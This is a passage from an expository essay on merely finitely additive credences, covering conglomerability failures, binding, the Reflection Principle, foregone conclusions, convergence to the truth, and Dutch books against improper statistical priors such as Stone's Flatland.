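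They recommend that Gretel bind herself at the start by irrevocably committing to refuse the second bet. If she can't, they say, she is punished "not for [her] irrationality, but for [her] inability to self bind". They argue that people make decisions one at a time, so if Gretel chooses rationally at each point, there is nothing left to criticise. A further rule about whole sequences of choices would give her no motive to act differently in any single choice.

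When the agent is offered all the conditional bets at once, "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" gives the same advice as it does for Eve and Satan's apple, so the agent should accept the bet against B and a large finite number of the conditional bets.

Committing in advance prevents the sure loss in Dubins's example. An agent that commits to refusing the second bet raises the value of its position from −0.70 to 0.05. Committing to accept the second bet only if the number is 10 or less is better, worth almost 0.30. Every higher cut-off is slightly better than the last, so there is no best plan. Ordinary updating sets the cut-off in a finite lottery, at 7 or 17 in the cases above, but in an infinite one the agent has to choose a cut-off and keep to it even when it later judges that it should accept the bet.

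The commitment need not be perfect. If the agent plans to refuse the second bet but has a 1 per cent chance of accepting it anyway, the value of the plan falls only from 0.05 to 0.0425. Eve is worse off in this respect when Satan offers her the pieces one after another. Arntzenius and colleagues, crediting the philosopher Jamie Dreier, note that if she has the same tiny, independent chance of giving in at each later piece, she is practically certain to take infinitely many.

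### Is the inability to bind to blame?

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects that giving Gretel the power to bind herself changes her decision problem. He distinguishes binding as an extra option, such as signing a contract that fixes one's later choices, from binding as the willpower to carry out a plan. He argues that the defence needs the first meaning, because an agent who follows standard decision theory will abandon a plan when the theory requires it, even if the agent has the willpower to continue. But if binding is an extra option, the defence shows only that the agent would have done well in a different situation, which does not excuse a theory that leads to a sure loss in the actual one.

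Meacham compares this with a defence of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their expected effects. In his example, a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo knows that Death has predicted which city he will go to and is waiting there. Each step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is in it, so he turns back. He wanders in the desert for hours, although he would rather be resting in either city. If he could bind himself to a destination, he would go straight there. The principle that Arntzenius and colleagues rely on would then imply that his wandering doesn't count against the theory, and Meacham thinks the principle excuses too much.

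He accepts a weaker principle, that we should not criticise a decision rule for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding the agent in advance. But other rules do avoid this result without binding. One is to always choose the act that the agent would have bound itself to at the start if it had been able to. In Dubins's example, an agent following this rule would refuse the second bet after a large number, without any prior commitment.

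This shows that the loss is avoidable, but avoiding it has a drawback. If the number 1,000 appears, the agent becomes certain of B, and so certain that the second bet would pay it 0.50, but Meacham's alternative rule requires it to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues would say that nothing the agent now believes or wants gives it a reason to refuse. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has some sympathy with a third view, that ideally rational agents must be able to bind themselves to future choices. He attributes this view to Arntzenius and colleagues, though they deny that lacking this ability is a defect of rationality. On this view, the sure loss reveals a shortcoming in the agent's control over its future choices, not in its credences.

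### Changing how the agent updates

An agent might escape the two-bet book by not letting its conditional credences determine its later ones. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) makes the case for conglomerability depend on this choice, arguing that conglomerability should be an axiom whenever people automatically compute their future beliefs by conditioning. An agent who uses conditional credences only to price today's conditional bets could then keep a non-conglomerable prior.

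But this freedom exposes the agent to a different book. Suppose it plans to become certain of A if the number is above 10. It now has credence 1/4,096 that the number will be 11, and credence 1 in B given 11. The bookmaker sells it a ticket on B for 1, void unless the number is 11. He also sells it a ticket that pays 0.50 if the number is 11, for half of 1/4,096, or about 0.0001. If any other number appears, the agent loses the price of the second ticket. If 11 appears, the agent is now certain of A and will sell the first ticket back for nothing. It then loses 1 on that ticket and gains just under 0.50 on the other. The agent loses money in every case, through three finite transactions and without any failure of conglomerability. It is therefore exploitable whether it follows its conditional credences or departs from them in this way, unless it can restrict its later bets.

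### What binding does not repair

The agent will pay up to 0.75 in advance for a device that makes it refuse the second bet. After seeing the number, whatever it is, the agent will be certain that it wasted the fee and missed a gain of 0.50. People often have good reason to restrict their future choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to distort his desires. Dubins's agent expects no such distortion, since its values will stay the same and it will update on true information exactly as its present conditional credences prescribe. Yet it now has credence 1/2 that it will become certain of something false.

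Arntzenius and colleagues admit that this counts against their view. It violates philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that a person's credence in a claim should equal the credence they expect to have in it later. Philosophers already knew of exceptions for people who expect to forget things or become irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues consider these new violations much more shocking, because they arise from ordinary updating without memory loss.

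An agent who picks the grouping can even choose what to believe. If Gabriel divides the planets into groups of five, each containing one odd-numbered planet, and asks which group contains God's choice, his credence in "odd" will fall to 1/5. With other groupings, he can bring it to any fraction between 0 and 1. Committing not to bet on the result would protect his money, but he would still reach the belief he had chosen.

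The same conflict can arise between two people with the same initial credences and the same interests. Suppose Hansel and Gretel share their winnings, and two independent fair lotteries produce the numbers i and j, as in Lévy's example. Hansel learns only i and becomes certain that j is larger, while Gretel learns only j and becomes certain that j is not larger. Each accepts a bet that pays $1 if they are right and costs $2 if they are wrong, so together they lose $1. A binding agreement beforehand not to bet would save the dollar, but they would still become certain of opposite conclusions, and each would be sure the agreement had cost them money.

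Arntzenius and colleagues accept these oddities because they think the alternatives are worse. To avoid every such case, they argue, we would have to require countable additivity and also forbid credences conditional on events of probability zero. We would then have no account of what Gretel should believe when she learns which line on the board the dart has hit, an event that had probability zero beforehand. Countable additivity alone would be enough to avoid Dubins's example, where every number has positive probability. An agent who violates it and cannot commit in advance has one easy substitute for commitment, which is to avoid looking at the number.

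## Evidence that misleads in a known direction

An agent that avoids looking at a number treats true information as dangerous. Evidence poses less risk to agents with countably additive credences, even when someone who wants to mislead them chooses what they observe and when the observations stop.

### A limit on misleading evidence

Suppose an experimenter wants to convince a colleague of a hypothesis H. The colleague has credence p in H and updates by Bayes's rule. The experimenter must report every result honestly but can collect data for as long as he likes. He stops and succeeds if the colleague's credence ever reaches a target q. If the colleague's credences are countably additive, they assign a probability of at most p/q to the experimenter succeeding.

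1. List the records of results on which the colleague's credence would first reach q. Success means that exactly one of these records occurs. (The list is countable if each observation has countably many possible results.)
2. Given any record on the list, H has probability at least q. The probability of "H and this record" is therefore at least q times the probability of the record.
3. Adding over the whole list, the probability of "H and success" is at least q times the probability of success.
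4. "H and success" can't be more probable than H, which has probability p. So the probability of success is at most p/q.

The same records limit the chance of success if H is false. Given any of these records, "not H" has probability at most 1 − q, so "not H and success" has probability at most (1 − q) × p/q. Dividing by 1 − p, the probability that H is false, gives the limit (1 − q)(p/q)/(1 − p).

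For example, an experimenter who wants to raise a credence in a hypothesis H from 0.1 to 0.9 has at most a 1/9 chance of succeeding, and at most a 1/81 chance if H is false. A test reaches both limits if it is always positive when H is true and has a 1/81 chance of being positive when H is false. A positive result then has an overall chance of 0.1 + 0.9/81, or 1/9, and raises the credence to exactly 0.9.

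Significance tests offer no such protection. In standard cases, an experimenter who tests at the 5 per cent level after every observation will eventually get a significant result, even if there is no effect. In 1962 Savage and other statisticians discussed what such optional stopping means for data analysis. Countably additive Bayesians can let the experimenter stop whenever he likes, because the limits already allow for it.

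### A foregone conclusion

In 1996 Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that an agent without countable additivity can be certain in advance how an experiment will change its opinion. They called this reasoning to a foregone conclusion. Dubins's example of the number on the screen is the simplest case. The agent's credence in B, the coin lottery, is 1/2 now and will be 1 after it sees any number. For p = 1/2 and q = 1, the limit on the chance of becoming certain of B would be 1/2, and there would be no chance if B is false. The agent instead has credence 1 that it will become certain of B, whether B is true or not.

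The proof fails at step 3. The records that make the agent certain of B are the individual numbers, whose probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These add up to 1/2, which equals the limit. But the agent gives "some number" a probability of 1, and the missing half isn't assigned to any record. In general, the probability of success can exceed p/q by at most the weight of the purely finitely additive part of the agent's credences, which is 1/2 here.

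An experimenter can exploit this only with an observation that has infinitely many possible results or with unlimited time. Suppose he reveals the number by saying whether it is 1, then whether it is 2, and so on.

| Answers so far | Credence in B |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| "No" to 1 | 1/3 |
| "No" to 1, 2 and 3 | 1/9 |
| "No" to 1 through 10 | 1/1,025 |
| "Yes" to any number | 1 |

Only finitely many records are possible within ten questions, so finite additivity is enough for step 3 and the limit holds. The agent's chance of becoming certain of B by then is just under 1/2. The same is true of any other deadline. After ten "no" answers, the agent is almost sure that B is false, but also sure that a "yes" will eventually come and make it certain of B.

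### Paying not to know

Kadane and colleagues also frame the problem as a decision. In one version, the agent may take or decline a bet that wins 1 if B is true and loses 2 if A is true. Its options have the following expected values under its present credences.

| | If B is true | If A is true | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bet | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Look at the number, then choose | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |

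The last two rows are the same because the agent knows it will take the bet whatever number it sees. Declining is the better act now, so looking first would cost the agent 0.5. It would pay up to that amount to avoid seeing the number, even though the information is free and accurate.

A countably additive agent with bounded stakes has no reason to do this. If it looks first, it can choose the best act for each result, and the average of these best values is at least as high as the average for any single act. By disintegrability, the average for a single act equals the value of choosing that act now. This equality fails for Dubins's agent, who values the bet at 1 given each number but at −0.5 overall.

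The result looks even stranger when compared with large finite lotteries. If A were a fair lottery on the numbers 1 to 1,000, looking would be worth about 0.49 to the agent. The agent would take the bet only after seeing a small number or one too large for A to produce. Looking would be worth almost 0.5 with a million tickets, and its value approaches 0.5 as the lottery grows, but it is −0.5 when the lottery is infinite.

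Kadane and colleagues considered several responses, including requiring countable additivity and accepting that the agent may reasonably pay to stay ignorant. Paying makes sense given the agent's credences, because it avoids a plan the agent values at −0.5. People sometimes avoid information because they expect to misread it or panic, but Dubins's agent foresees no such flaw in its later reasoning.

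A third response is to doubt that the agent should update by Bayes's rule, since its conditional credences need only set the prices of today's conditional bets. If the agent kept a credence of 1/2 in B after seeing the number, it would decline the bet and the evidence would not harm it. *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) analyses a paradox of the same kind and connects it to the geometry of finitely additive beliefs. However, planning to depart from Bayes's rule can expose the agent to a different Dutch book, and it does not remove the underlying conflict between present and future opinion.

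### The breach of Reflection

The Reflection Principle describes that conflict without reference to money. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) states its general form, in which a person's current opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions that the person thinks they may have about it at a given later time. In a more specific form, for people with precise credences, a person's credence in A, on the supposition that their later credence in A will be x, should be x. This implies the simpler rule that current credence should equal expected later credence.

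Van Fraassen's example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain on the evening news and will update the forecast overnight. Suppose the forecaster's own procedures would produce a morning forecast below 20 per cent whatever the overnight data. The evening forecast is then defective, since listeners use it as the best available estimate of the morning one. Van Fraassen appeals here to the forecaster's professional integrity rather than to Dutch books, because he thinks Dutch books depend on an oversimplified theory of decision.

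Dubins's agent is in the same position as the forecaster. If it faced a hundred independent screens, it would expect about fifty of the numbers to come from A, yet it would end up certain that each one came from B.

Van Fraassen argues that anyone who updates by Bayes's rule automatically satisfies Reflection, because the possible bodies of evidence form a partition and the probability of an event is a weighted average of its conditional probabilities across that partition. Without countable additivity, this averaging can fail, so an agent can follow Bayes's rule and still violate Reflection.

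His defence of the principle against other counterexamples does not help this agent. He says that if someone expects to be drunk or hypnotised, their later statements may not express genuine opinions. If they expect to stay in control, they should commit themselves to changing their minds only in ways they now endorse. Dubins's agent will stay in control but has no way of updating that it could endorse by this standard. Huisman (2015), in *Reflecting on finite additivity*, argues that every other rule for updating produces the same conflict.

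Suppose the agent gives probability 1/16 to seeing the number 3, and plans to have credence 1/2 in B if it does. It now has credence 0 in "A is true and the number is 3", but its expected later credence in this combination is 1/16 × 1/2, or 1/32. The two are equal only if the agent plans to be certain of B after seeing 3. The same is true of every other number, so to satisfy Reflection for all these combinations, the agent must plan to be certain of B whatever number it sees, which violates Reflection for B.

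Starting out certain of B would help the agent in this example. In Lévy's example of two independent fair lotteries, no initial credence is enough, because seeing either number makes the agent certain that the other is larger. If the agent will see the numbers at different times, and will have forgotten the first when it sees the second, Reflection requires it to have credences of both 1 and 0 in the same event. Infinitesimals don't help either, because they only change the agent's later credence in B from 1 to a number infinitely close to 1, which is still far from 1/2.

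Huisman would keep merely finitely additive credences and weaken Reflection instead. The agent's current credence would have to lie within a range that includes the credences the agent would reach by learning less than it actually will. For example, if the screen showed only numbers up to 10 and otherwise reported "above 10", the agent's credence in B would become either 1 or 1/1,025, and its current credence of 1/2 lies between these. But the agent knows it will see the exact number, and it is hard to see why it should set that knowledge aside, except to protect its prior.

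### Certainty about learning the truth

Theorems by Lévy, Joseph Doob, and David Blackwell with Dubins show that countably additive agents can expect a longer series of observations to correct such errors. Such an agent's successive credences in a hypothesis form a martingale, which means that the expected value of the next credence always equals the current one. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges to a limit with probability 1. If the complete data would determine whether the hypothesis is true, then with probability 1 the limit is 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false.

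In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) regards these theorems as an embarrassment for Bayesians. He considers an agent who sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and must judge whether the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually repeat in a cycle. No finite string of digits settles the question. For any Bayesian agent, a rich infinite family of sequences would prevent its opinion from converging to the truth, yet a countably additive agent must be certain that it will not meet any of them. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance, which he calls "orgulity".

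Elga (*Bayesian humility*, 2015) replies that this is no objection to Bayesians who reject countable additivity. He calls an agent humble if it is less than certain that its opinions will converge to the truth given suitable evidence. Bayesians who require only finite additivity can accept even extreme humility as rational.

Pomatto and Sandroni (2017) illustrate this with a construction in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*. Suppose an agent watches an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. It has credence 0.01 that the sequence follows some law for ever, divided among a countable list of possible laws. The remaining 0.99 goes to a rival hypothesis, on which the sequence follows one of the same laws up to a time chosen by a fair infinite lottery and none of them afterwards. That time is almost certain to be later than any given observation, so the two hypotheses give every finite string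 the same probability, and no data can favour one over the other. The agent's credence in a permanent law stays at 0.01 for ever, even if the sequence does follow one.

Elga's reply shows that coherence in de Finetti's sense does not require confidence in convergence. It is less clear that his agent should be called humble, because it has decided in advance that no evidence will change its mind about permanent laws. Giving up countable additivity also permits the agent who learns a number by asking one question at a time. That agent is certain that its credence in B will converge to 1, yet has credence 1/2 that B is false. Another way to avoid Belot's conclusion is to allow imprecise credences. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) notes that convergence is not guaranteed for agents with such credences.

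### Where convergence survives

The convergence theorems still hold for some agents whose credences are merely finitely additive. Dubins and Savage had studied agents who have a finitely additive probability for the first observation and, after every possible record of observations, another for the next one. These one-step credences determine the probabilities of certain events involving the whole infinite sequence. *Some Finitely Additive Probability* (Purves and Sudderth 1976) extends the method to the more complicated events in the classical limit theorems and shows that many of those theorems still hold, including martingale convergence.

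The agent who never changes its mind about laws does not belong to this class. Each digit has only two possible values, so the agent's one-step credences are countably additive, and Purves and Sudderth's method gives the same result as the standard theory. The agent predicts each next digit exactly as someone certain of a permanent law would, so the method would give a permanent law probability 1. The agent can keep its credence in a permanent law at 0.01 only if its opinions about each step do not determine its opinion about the infinite sequence.

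Dubins's agent does not qualify because it builds its credences in the wrong order. It first assigns probabilities to A and B and then to the numbers under each, but it observes the number first. If it started with the numbers and then specified its credence in B given each one, that credence would be 1 every time, and its overall credence in B would have to be 1 too. Merely finitely additive agents can avoid a foregone conclusion in a planned series of observations by fitting their priors to the order in which the data will arrive, but they may lose this protection if someone changes the plan.

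### Two kinds of doubt about induction

Pomatto and Sandroni divide doubts about learning from experience into two kinds, which they name after David Hume and Nelson Goodman. A Humean sceptic doubts that any amount of regular data can show that nature follows a law at all. The agent with a fixed credence of 0.01 is an extreme example. A sceptic of Goodman's kind may accept that there is a law but doubts that data can identify it.

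In a simple example of Goodman's kind, an agent gives credence 1/2 to each of two laws, "1 for ever" and "1 at first, then 0 for ever", with a fair infinite lottery choosing the time of the first 0 under the second law. Under that law, the first 0 is almost certain to come after the first million terms, so seeing a million 1s leaves the agent's credence in "1 for ever" at 1/2. If the coin lottery chose the time instead, that credence would reach 1,024/1,025 after only ten 1s.

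An agent whose beliefs are countably additive has neither kind of scepticism. Pomatto and Sandroni show that an agent whose beliefs are only finitely additive can have either kind without the other. Some such agents are certain that they will eventually learn whether nature follows a law, including when it follows none, so rejecting countable additivity does not guarantee humility. But an agent must have at least one kind of scepticism if countable additivity fails for events built in finitely many steps from finite records and individual laws. For those events, countable additivity is equivalent to confidence that enough regular data will reveal the true law.

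These results require the agent to give every law on its list some positive probability, and they concern what happens for ever. But Pomatto and Sandroni prove that every coherent agent, countably additive or not, must become almost certain that a law it has seen hold for long enough will hold for any fixed number of further observations, such as the next thousand.

The proof uses only ordinary conditional probability. Let c be the agent's initial credence in "1 for ever". The probability of seeing t 1s in a row never rises as t grows and is never lower than c, so it approaches a positive limit. Given t 1s so far, the probability that the next thousand observations are all 1s is the probability of t + 1000 1s in a row divided by the probability of t 1s in a row. Both probabilities approach the same limit as t grows, so the ratio approaches 1.

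The argument also limits how often the agent can doubt that the 1s will continue. Suppose c is 0.01 and the 1s arrive in blocks of a thousand. Each time the agent gives the next block less than a 0.9 chance of being all 1s, and the block is all 1s, the probability of the complete record falls by more than a tenth. That probability can't fall below 0.01, and 0.9⁴⁴ is less than 0.01, so this can happen at most 43 times.

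De Finetti thought that in the problem of induction "everything reduces to the notion of conditional probability", and this theorem supports him for bounded predictions. It also weakens Elga's answer to Belot, since some confidence in learning from experience remains without countable additivity. The agent with a fixed credence of 0.01 in a permanent law gives every finite string the same probability as someone who is certain of such a law, so they would agree on the price of every bet that a fixed number of observations could settle.

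## Improper priors in statistics and the bets that beat them

Like the agents in earlier sections, statisticians often treat infinitely many hypotheses alike, but they do so unintentionally. They use an improper prior to express ignorance and then quote the resulting probabilities as if they were credences.

### From infinite weight to a probability

Bayes's formula gives the posterior probability of the hypothesis that a parameter has the value θ. It multiplies the prior weight g(θ) by f(x | θ), the probability of the data x given θ, then divides by the sum of f(x | t)g(t) over all values t. For a continuous parameter, an integral replaces the sum. The weights can add up to infinity as long as the divisor is finite.

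For example, suppose an instrument measures an unknown integer and is equally likely to show the right value, one too low or one too high. If every integer has prior weight 1, a reading of 7 leaves weight 1/3 on each of 6, 7 and 8 and 0 on every other integer. These weights sum to 1, so the divisor is 1 and 6, 7 and 8 each have posterior probability 1/3. If the reading had nothing to do with the integer, the divisor would be infinite and the formula would give no answer.

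Statisticians call the result a formal posterior because the usual derivation of Bayes's formula from a joint probability for parameters and data does not apply. The formal posterior is an ordinary, countably additive probability, so problems appear only when we compare it with the agent's earlier prices or with the probabilities in the statistical model.

### A count that always lowers the price

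*Remarks on Improper “Ignorance” Priors* gives an example with two counts, X and Y. We can think of X as the number of calls a switchboard receives in one hour, and Y as the number it receives in a separate period of λ hours. Both follow Poisson distributions, the standard model for random arrivals. X has mean θ and Y has mean λθ. The agent's prior for θ is proper, with density θe^(−θ) and mean 2. Its prior for λ is flat over all positive numbers.

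Before seeing Y, the agent gives "X = 2" the probability

½ ∫ θ²e^(−θ) × θe^(−θ) dθ = ½ ∫ θ³e^(−2θ) dθ = ½ × 6/16 = 3/16.

Now suppose Y turns out to be y. To update its opinion about θ, the agent adds up the probability of y over all values of λ. The result is 1/θ, whatever y is. The posterior density of θ is therefore proportional to θe^(−θ) × 1/θ, or e^(−θ), which has mean 1. The probability of "X = 2" becomes

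½ ∫ θ²e^(−2θ) dθ = ½ × 2/8 = 1/8.

This is another failure of conglomerability, and a bookmaker can exploit it with two bets. He sells the agent a ticket on "X = 2" for 0.187, slightly less than the 0.1875 that the agent thinks it is worth. Once Y is known, he buys the ticket back for 0.126, slightly more than the agent's new value of 0.125. The agent considers both trades favourable but loses 0.061, nearly 1/16, whatever X and Y are.

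The problem is the combination of the two prices. Let φ be λθ, the mean of Y. In terms of θ and φ, the same improper prior is the product of a flat weighting for φ and the density e^(−θ) for θ. This reading gives "X = 2" a probability of 1/8 from the start, and the two bets no longer work. The improper prior doesn't determine which reading is right, because it gives infinite total weight to every range of values of θ, so the agent made an additional choice when it quoted 3/16.

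With a proper prior for λ, the price can't fall after every count. If λ is uniform between 0 and a million, the agent's price for "X = 2" is about 0.125 after a count of 1,000 but about 0.23 after a count of a million. Very large counts are evidence for a large θ, since λ cannot exceed its ceiling. The average price over all counts is 3/16. With a higher ceiling, it takes a larger count to raise the price, and with a flat improper prior no count raises it.

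### A profit on average

Robert Buehler and A. P. Feddersen published a subtler example in 1963. Suppose two measurements, x₁ and x₂, come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each measurement is equally likely to be above or below μ, so the probability that μ lies between them is 0.50 for every μ and σ. A common improper prior, due to Harold Jeffreys, is flat in μ and gives σ a weight proportional to 1/σ. For every pair of measurements, the posterior probability under this prior that μ lies between them is also 0.50.

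So far the model and the posterior agree, but they disagree on samples where |t| is at most 1.5, with t = (x₁ + x₂)/(x₁ − x₂). In these samples, the measurements are far apart compared with their distance from zero. The posterior probability that μ lies between the measurements is still 0.50 for each of these samples, but Buehler and Feddersen showed that the model's probability, conditional on |t| being at most 1.5, is above 0.518 for every μ and σ.

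A gambler can therefore buy a ticket on "μ lies between the two measurements" for 0.50 whenever |t| is at most 1.5, and only then. The expected profit on each ticket is more than 0.018, whatever the values of μ and σ. The gambler loses 0.50 whenever μ lies outside that range, so a profit is not certain. The gambler has to buy many tickets to be confident of coming out ahead.

The expected profit per sample also has no positive minimum. If μ is 0, about 63 per cent of samples qualify and about 80 per cent of the tickets pay, so the gambler expects to make about 0.19 per sample. If μ is ten times σ, fewer than one sample in a trillion qualifies, so the gambler almost never bets.

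### Flatland

Mervyn Stone's Flatland problem of 1976 produces a much larger loss. *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments* (Druilhet, 2017) describes it with a four-sided die whose faces carry the symbols a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹. Someone tosses the die an unknown and probably large number of times and records the results in order. If a symbol comes immediately after its inverse in the record, both are erased. The symbols are like steps east, north, west and south by a walker who trails a thread and winds it in when retracing a step. The remaining symbols form a path θ, which the statistician does not see. The person then tosses the die once more, applies the same rule, and shows the resulting path x to the statistician, who must guess θ.

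For any given non-empty starting path, three of the four faces lengthen the path and the fourth cancels its last symbol, so the probability that the last toss lengthened the path is 3/4. If the starting path was empty, the probability is 1 because there was nothing to cancel.

Suppose the statistician gives every possible starting path the same weight and observes the path a, b, a⁻¹, b. One of the four possible starting paths is a, b, a⁻¹, in which case the last toss was b and lengthened the path. The other three consist of the observed path followed by a, b or a⁻¹, which the last toss cancelled. Each of the four would have led to the observed path with probability 1/4, so each has posterior probability 1/4. The posterior probability that the last toss lengthened the path is therefore 1/4, as it is for every observed path except the empty one, where it is 0.

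The probability that the path grew is at least 3/4 given any parameter value but at most 1/4 given any data set, a conflict Stone called strong inconsistency. A gambler who buys a ticket on "the path grew" at the statistician's posterior price has an expected profit of at least 0.50, whatever the starting path. Unlike Buehler and Feddersen's gambler, this one can bet on every sample.

If the statistician also accepts conditional bets based on the model, the loss becomes certain. For each possible starting path, a bookmaker sells the statistician a ticket on "the path grew" for 3/4, void unless that was the starting path. For each possible final path, the bookmaker buys from the statistician a ticket on the same event for 1/4 or less, void unless that is the final path. One ticket of each kind takes effect and their payouts cancel, so the statistician loses the difference in price, which is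 at least 0.50.

The cause is that the number of paths triples with each extra step: there are 4 paths of length 1, 12 of length 2, and 36 of length 3. A flat prior over paths therefore gives nine times as much weight to length 11 as to length 9. If the observed path has length 10, the model gives odds of 3 to 1 for growth, but the prior gives odds of 9 to 1 for the longer starting paths, so the combined odds are 3 to 1 against growth.

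Druilhet removes the conflict with a different improper prior, which gives every length equal weight and divides that weight equally among the paths of that length. The posterior probability of growth is then 3/4 for every observed path with at least two symbols. He concludes that the paradox comes from an unsuitable choice of prior and not from impropriety itself. Calling a prior "flat" obscures this choice, since a prior that is flat over paths is far from flat over lengths.

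In 1985, Fraser, Monette and Ng published a simpler case that uses the flat prior on the positive integers. Given a parameter θ, the observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down (for θ = 1, the halved value counts as 1). If θ is 5, x is 10, 11 or 2. The probability that x came from halving is 1/3 for every θ above 1. But if x is 5, θ could be 2, 10 or 11, and x came from halving in two of these three cases. Under the flat prior, the posterior probability of halving is at least 2/3 for every x. A gambler who bets against halving at the posterior price therefore expects to gain 1/3 for every θ above 1.

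### Which priors are safe

*On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* (Heath and Sudderth, 1976 report; journal article 1978) characterises the posteriors that avoid such losses. It describes a game in which a master of ceremonies picks a parameter value θ, draws data x from the model and shows x to a bookie and a gambler. The bookie posts odds on θ, the gambler places finitely many bets, and the master of ceremonies then reveals θ. The bookie's odds are coherent if no betting strategy gives the gambler an expected profit of at least some fixed positive amount for every θ.

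They proved that a posterior is coherent if and only if it comes from some finitely additive prior. This means that every bounded payoff that depends on θ and x has the same average whether we average over the data given θ and then over the prior, or over the posterior given x and then over the data.

If the posterior passes this test for some prior, every strategy for betting at the bookie's odds has an average profit of 0 under that prior. No strategy can then have an expected profit of at least, say, 0.01 for every θ, because its average profit would be at least 0.01 too. For the converse, Heath and Sudderth use a standard theorem about separating convex sets to show that if no strategy has such a guaranteed expected profit, some finitely additive prior gives every strategy an average profit of 0.

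The theorem supports de Finetti's position, because coherence in this sense does not require countable additivity. But the test requires more than de Finetti's original one, since the gambler can choose a different bet for each of infinitely many possible observations, while de Finetti allowed only finite lists of conditional bets. The test also covers only the odds posted after the data, so it would not detect the agent in the Poisson example, whose mistake involved its earlier price.

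The theorem explains why Buehler and Feddersen's gambler does not refute Jeffreys's prior. Heath and Sudderth prove that this prior's posterior for a normal mean and variance is coherent, so it comes from a finitely additive prior under which the gambler's average profit is 0. Since every ticket has an expected profit of more than 0.018, the finitely additive prior must give probability 0 to the samples on which the gambler bets, those with |t| at most 1.5. It does so because it makes μ almost certain to be enormous compared with σ. The bookie is therefore coherent, but that gives little reassurance to someone who has just seen such a sample.

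Some formal posteriors can be exploited. In Heath and Sudderth's counterexample, the observation x is uniform between θ/2 and 3θ/2, where θ is an unknown positive number with a flat prior. Given any θ, the chance that θ is no larger than x is 1/2. But the posterior probability that θ is no larger than x is log(3/2)/log 3, or about 0.37, for every x. A gambler who pays 0.37 for a ticket worth 1 if θ is no larger than x therefore expects to gain about 0.13, whatever θ is.

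The flat prior also leads to worse estimates, even if nobody bets. If we measure error as a fraction of the estimate, the best estimate under the flat prior's posterior is 4x/3, which has an average error of about 0.284. An estimate of about 1.155x lowers the average error to 0.268 for every θ. Giving θ a weight of 1/θ instead of 1 removes the discrepancy in the betting example, because the posterior probability that θ is no larger than x becomes 1/2.

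The weight 1/θ suits this problem because multiplying θ by a constant multiplies the data by the same constant, as when we change from metres to feet. It gives the range from 1 to 2 the same weight as the range from 2 to 4, so a change of units does not affect it. A flat prior gives the second range twice as much weight. For a normal mean, the natural change is instead a shift of the origin, which does not affect a flat prior.

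### Amenable groups

A collection of changes, such as shifts or rescalings, is a group if combining any two of them or undoing any one gives another change in the collection. The group is amenable if some finitely additive probability on it stays the same under every change in the group. Heath and Sudderth show that if the changes in an amenable group generate all the possible distributions of the data from one countably additive distribution, such an invariant prior leads to a coherent posterior. They use Erling Følner's equivalent condition for amenability, that the group contains large regions whose edges are negligible.

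On a line, an interval of length 1,000 has negligible edges. If we shift it by 1, it loses 1 unit at one end and gains 1 at the other, a change of 0.2 per cent of its length. Longer intervals change by a smaller proportion. Flatland's paths also form a group, the free group on two symbols, but it has no regions with negligible edges. For example, about two thirds of the paths with at most 100 symbols have exactly 100, so most of that region is at its edge. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) cites a result by Morris Eaton and William Sudderth that strong inconsistency can't occur when the underlying group is amenable.

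The difference also matters for standard statistical methods. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, show that a widely recommended uninformative prior for covariance matrices, which describe how several quantities vary together, is open to a Dutch book. Eaton (2008), in *Dutch book in simple multivariate normal prediction*, considers predicting the next observation of two or more normally distributed quantities with mean zero. Jeffreys's prior for this problem is invariant under all linear changes of coordinates, and the group of these changes is not amenable.

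The smaller group of lower triangular matrices with positive diagonal entries is amenable, and its invariant prior gives a safe prediction. Eaton proves that any other prediction with a density that respects this smaller group is strongly inconsistent if it differs more than trivially from the safe one. The gambler bets that the next observation will fall where the agent's density is lower than the safe density. Simply treating the sample covariance matrix as the true covariance matrix gives one of these losing predictions. But the safe prediction depends on the order in which we list the quantities, so listing height before weight can give a different prediction from listing weight before height, even though an ignorant agent has no reason to prefer either order.

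| Problem | Prior weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mean | flat | coherent |
| Normal mean and standard deviation | 1/σ | coherent |
| Uniform data with unknown scale θ | flat | expected loss of 0.13 |
| Uniform data with unknown scale θ | 1/θ | coherent |
| Flatland | flat over paths | expected loss of at least 0.50 |
| Covariance matrix, two or more quantities | Jeffreys's prior | Dutch book |
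| Covariance matrix, two or more quantities | invariant prior for triangular matrices | coherent |

### Limits of proper priors

The usual defence of an improper prior is that it approximates a proper one. *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?* calls an unbounded prior "at best a convenient approximation", since a scientist could always put some limit on the scale of a measuring instrument. The improper prior should then give results close to those of a proper prior, but "close" can mean two different things here.

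In the weaker sense, we keep the data fixed. We restrict the improper prior to a bounded range and calculate the posterior for the observed x. As we widen the range, this posterior approaches the formal posterior whenever the formal posterior is proper. Flatland and the normal mean both pass this test, so we can't use it to distinguish safe priors from unsafe ones.

The stronger meaning involves averaging over the data that the proper prior predicts. Druilhet calculates this average for Flatland with a uniform prior on all paths of length M or less. If the observed path is non-empty and shorter than M, the posterior probability of growth is 1/4, as under the flat improper prior. If it has length M or M + 1, growth is certain, because the prior excludes the longer starting paths. The observed path has one of these two lengths about 2/3 of the time, however large M is. The average probability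 of growth is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4, which matches the model.

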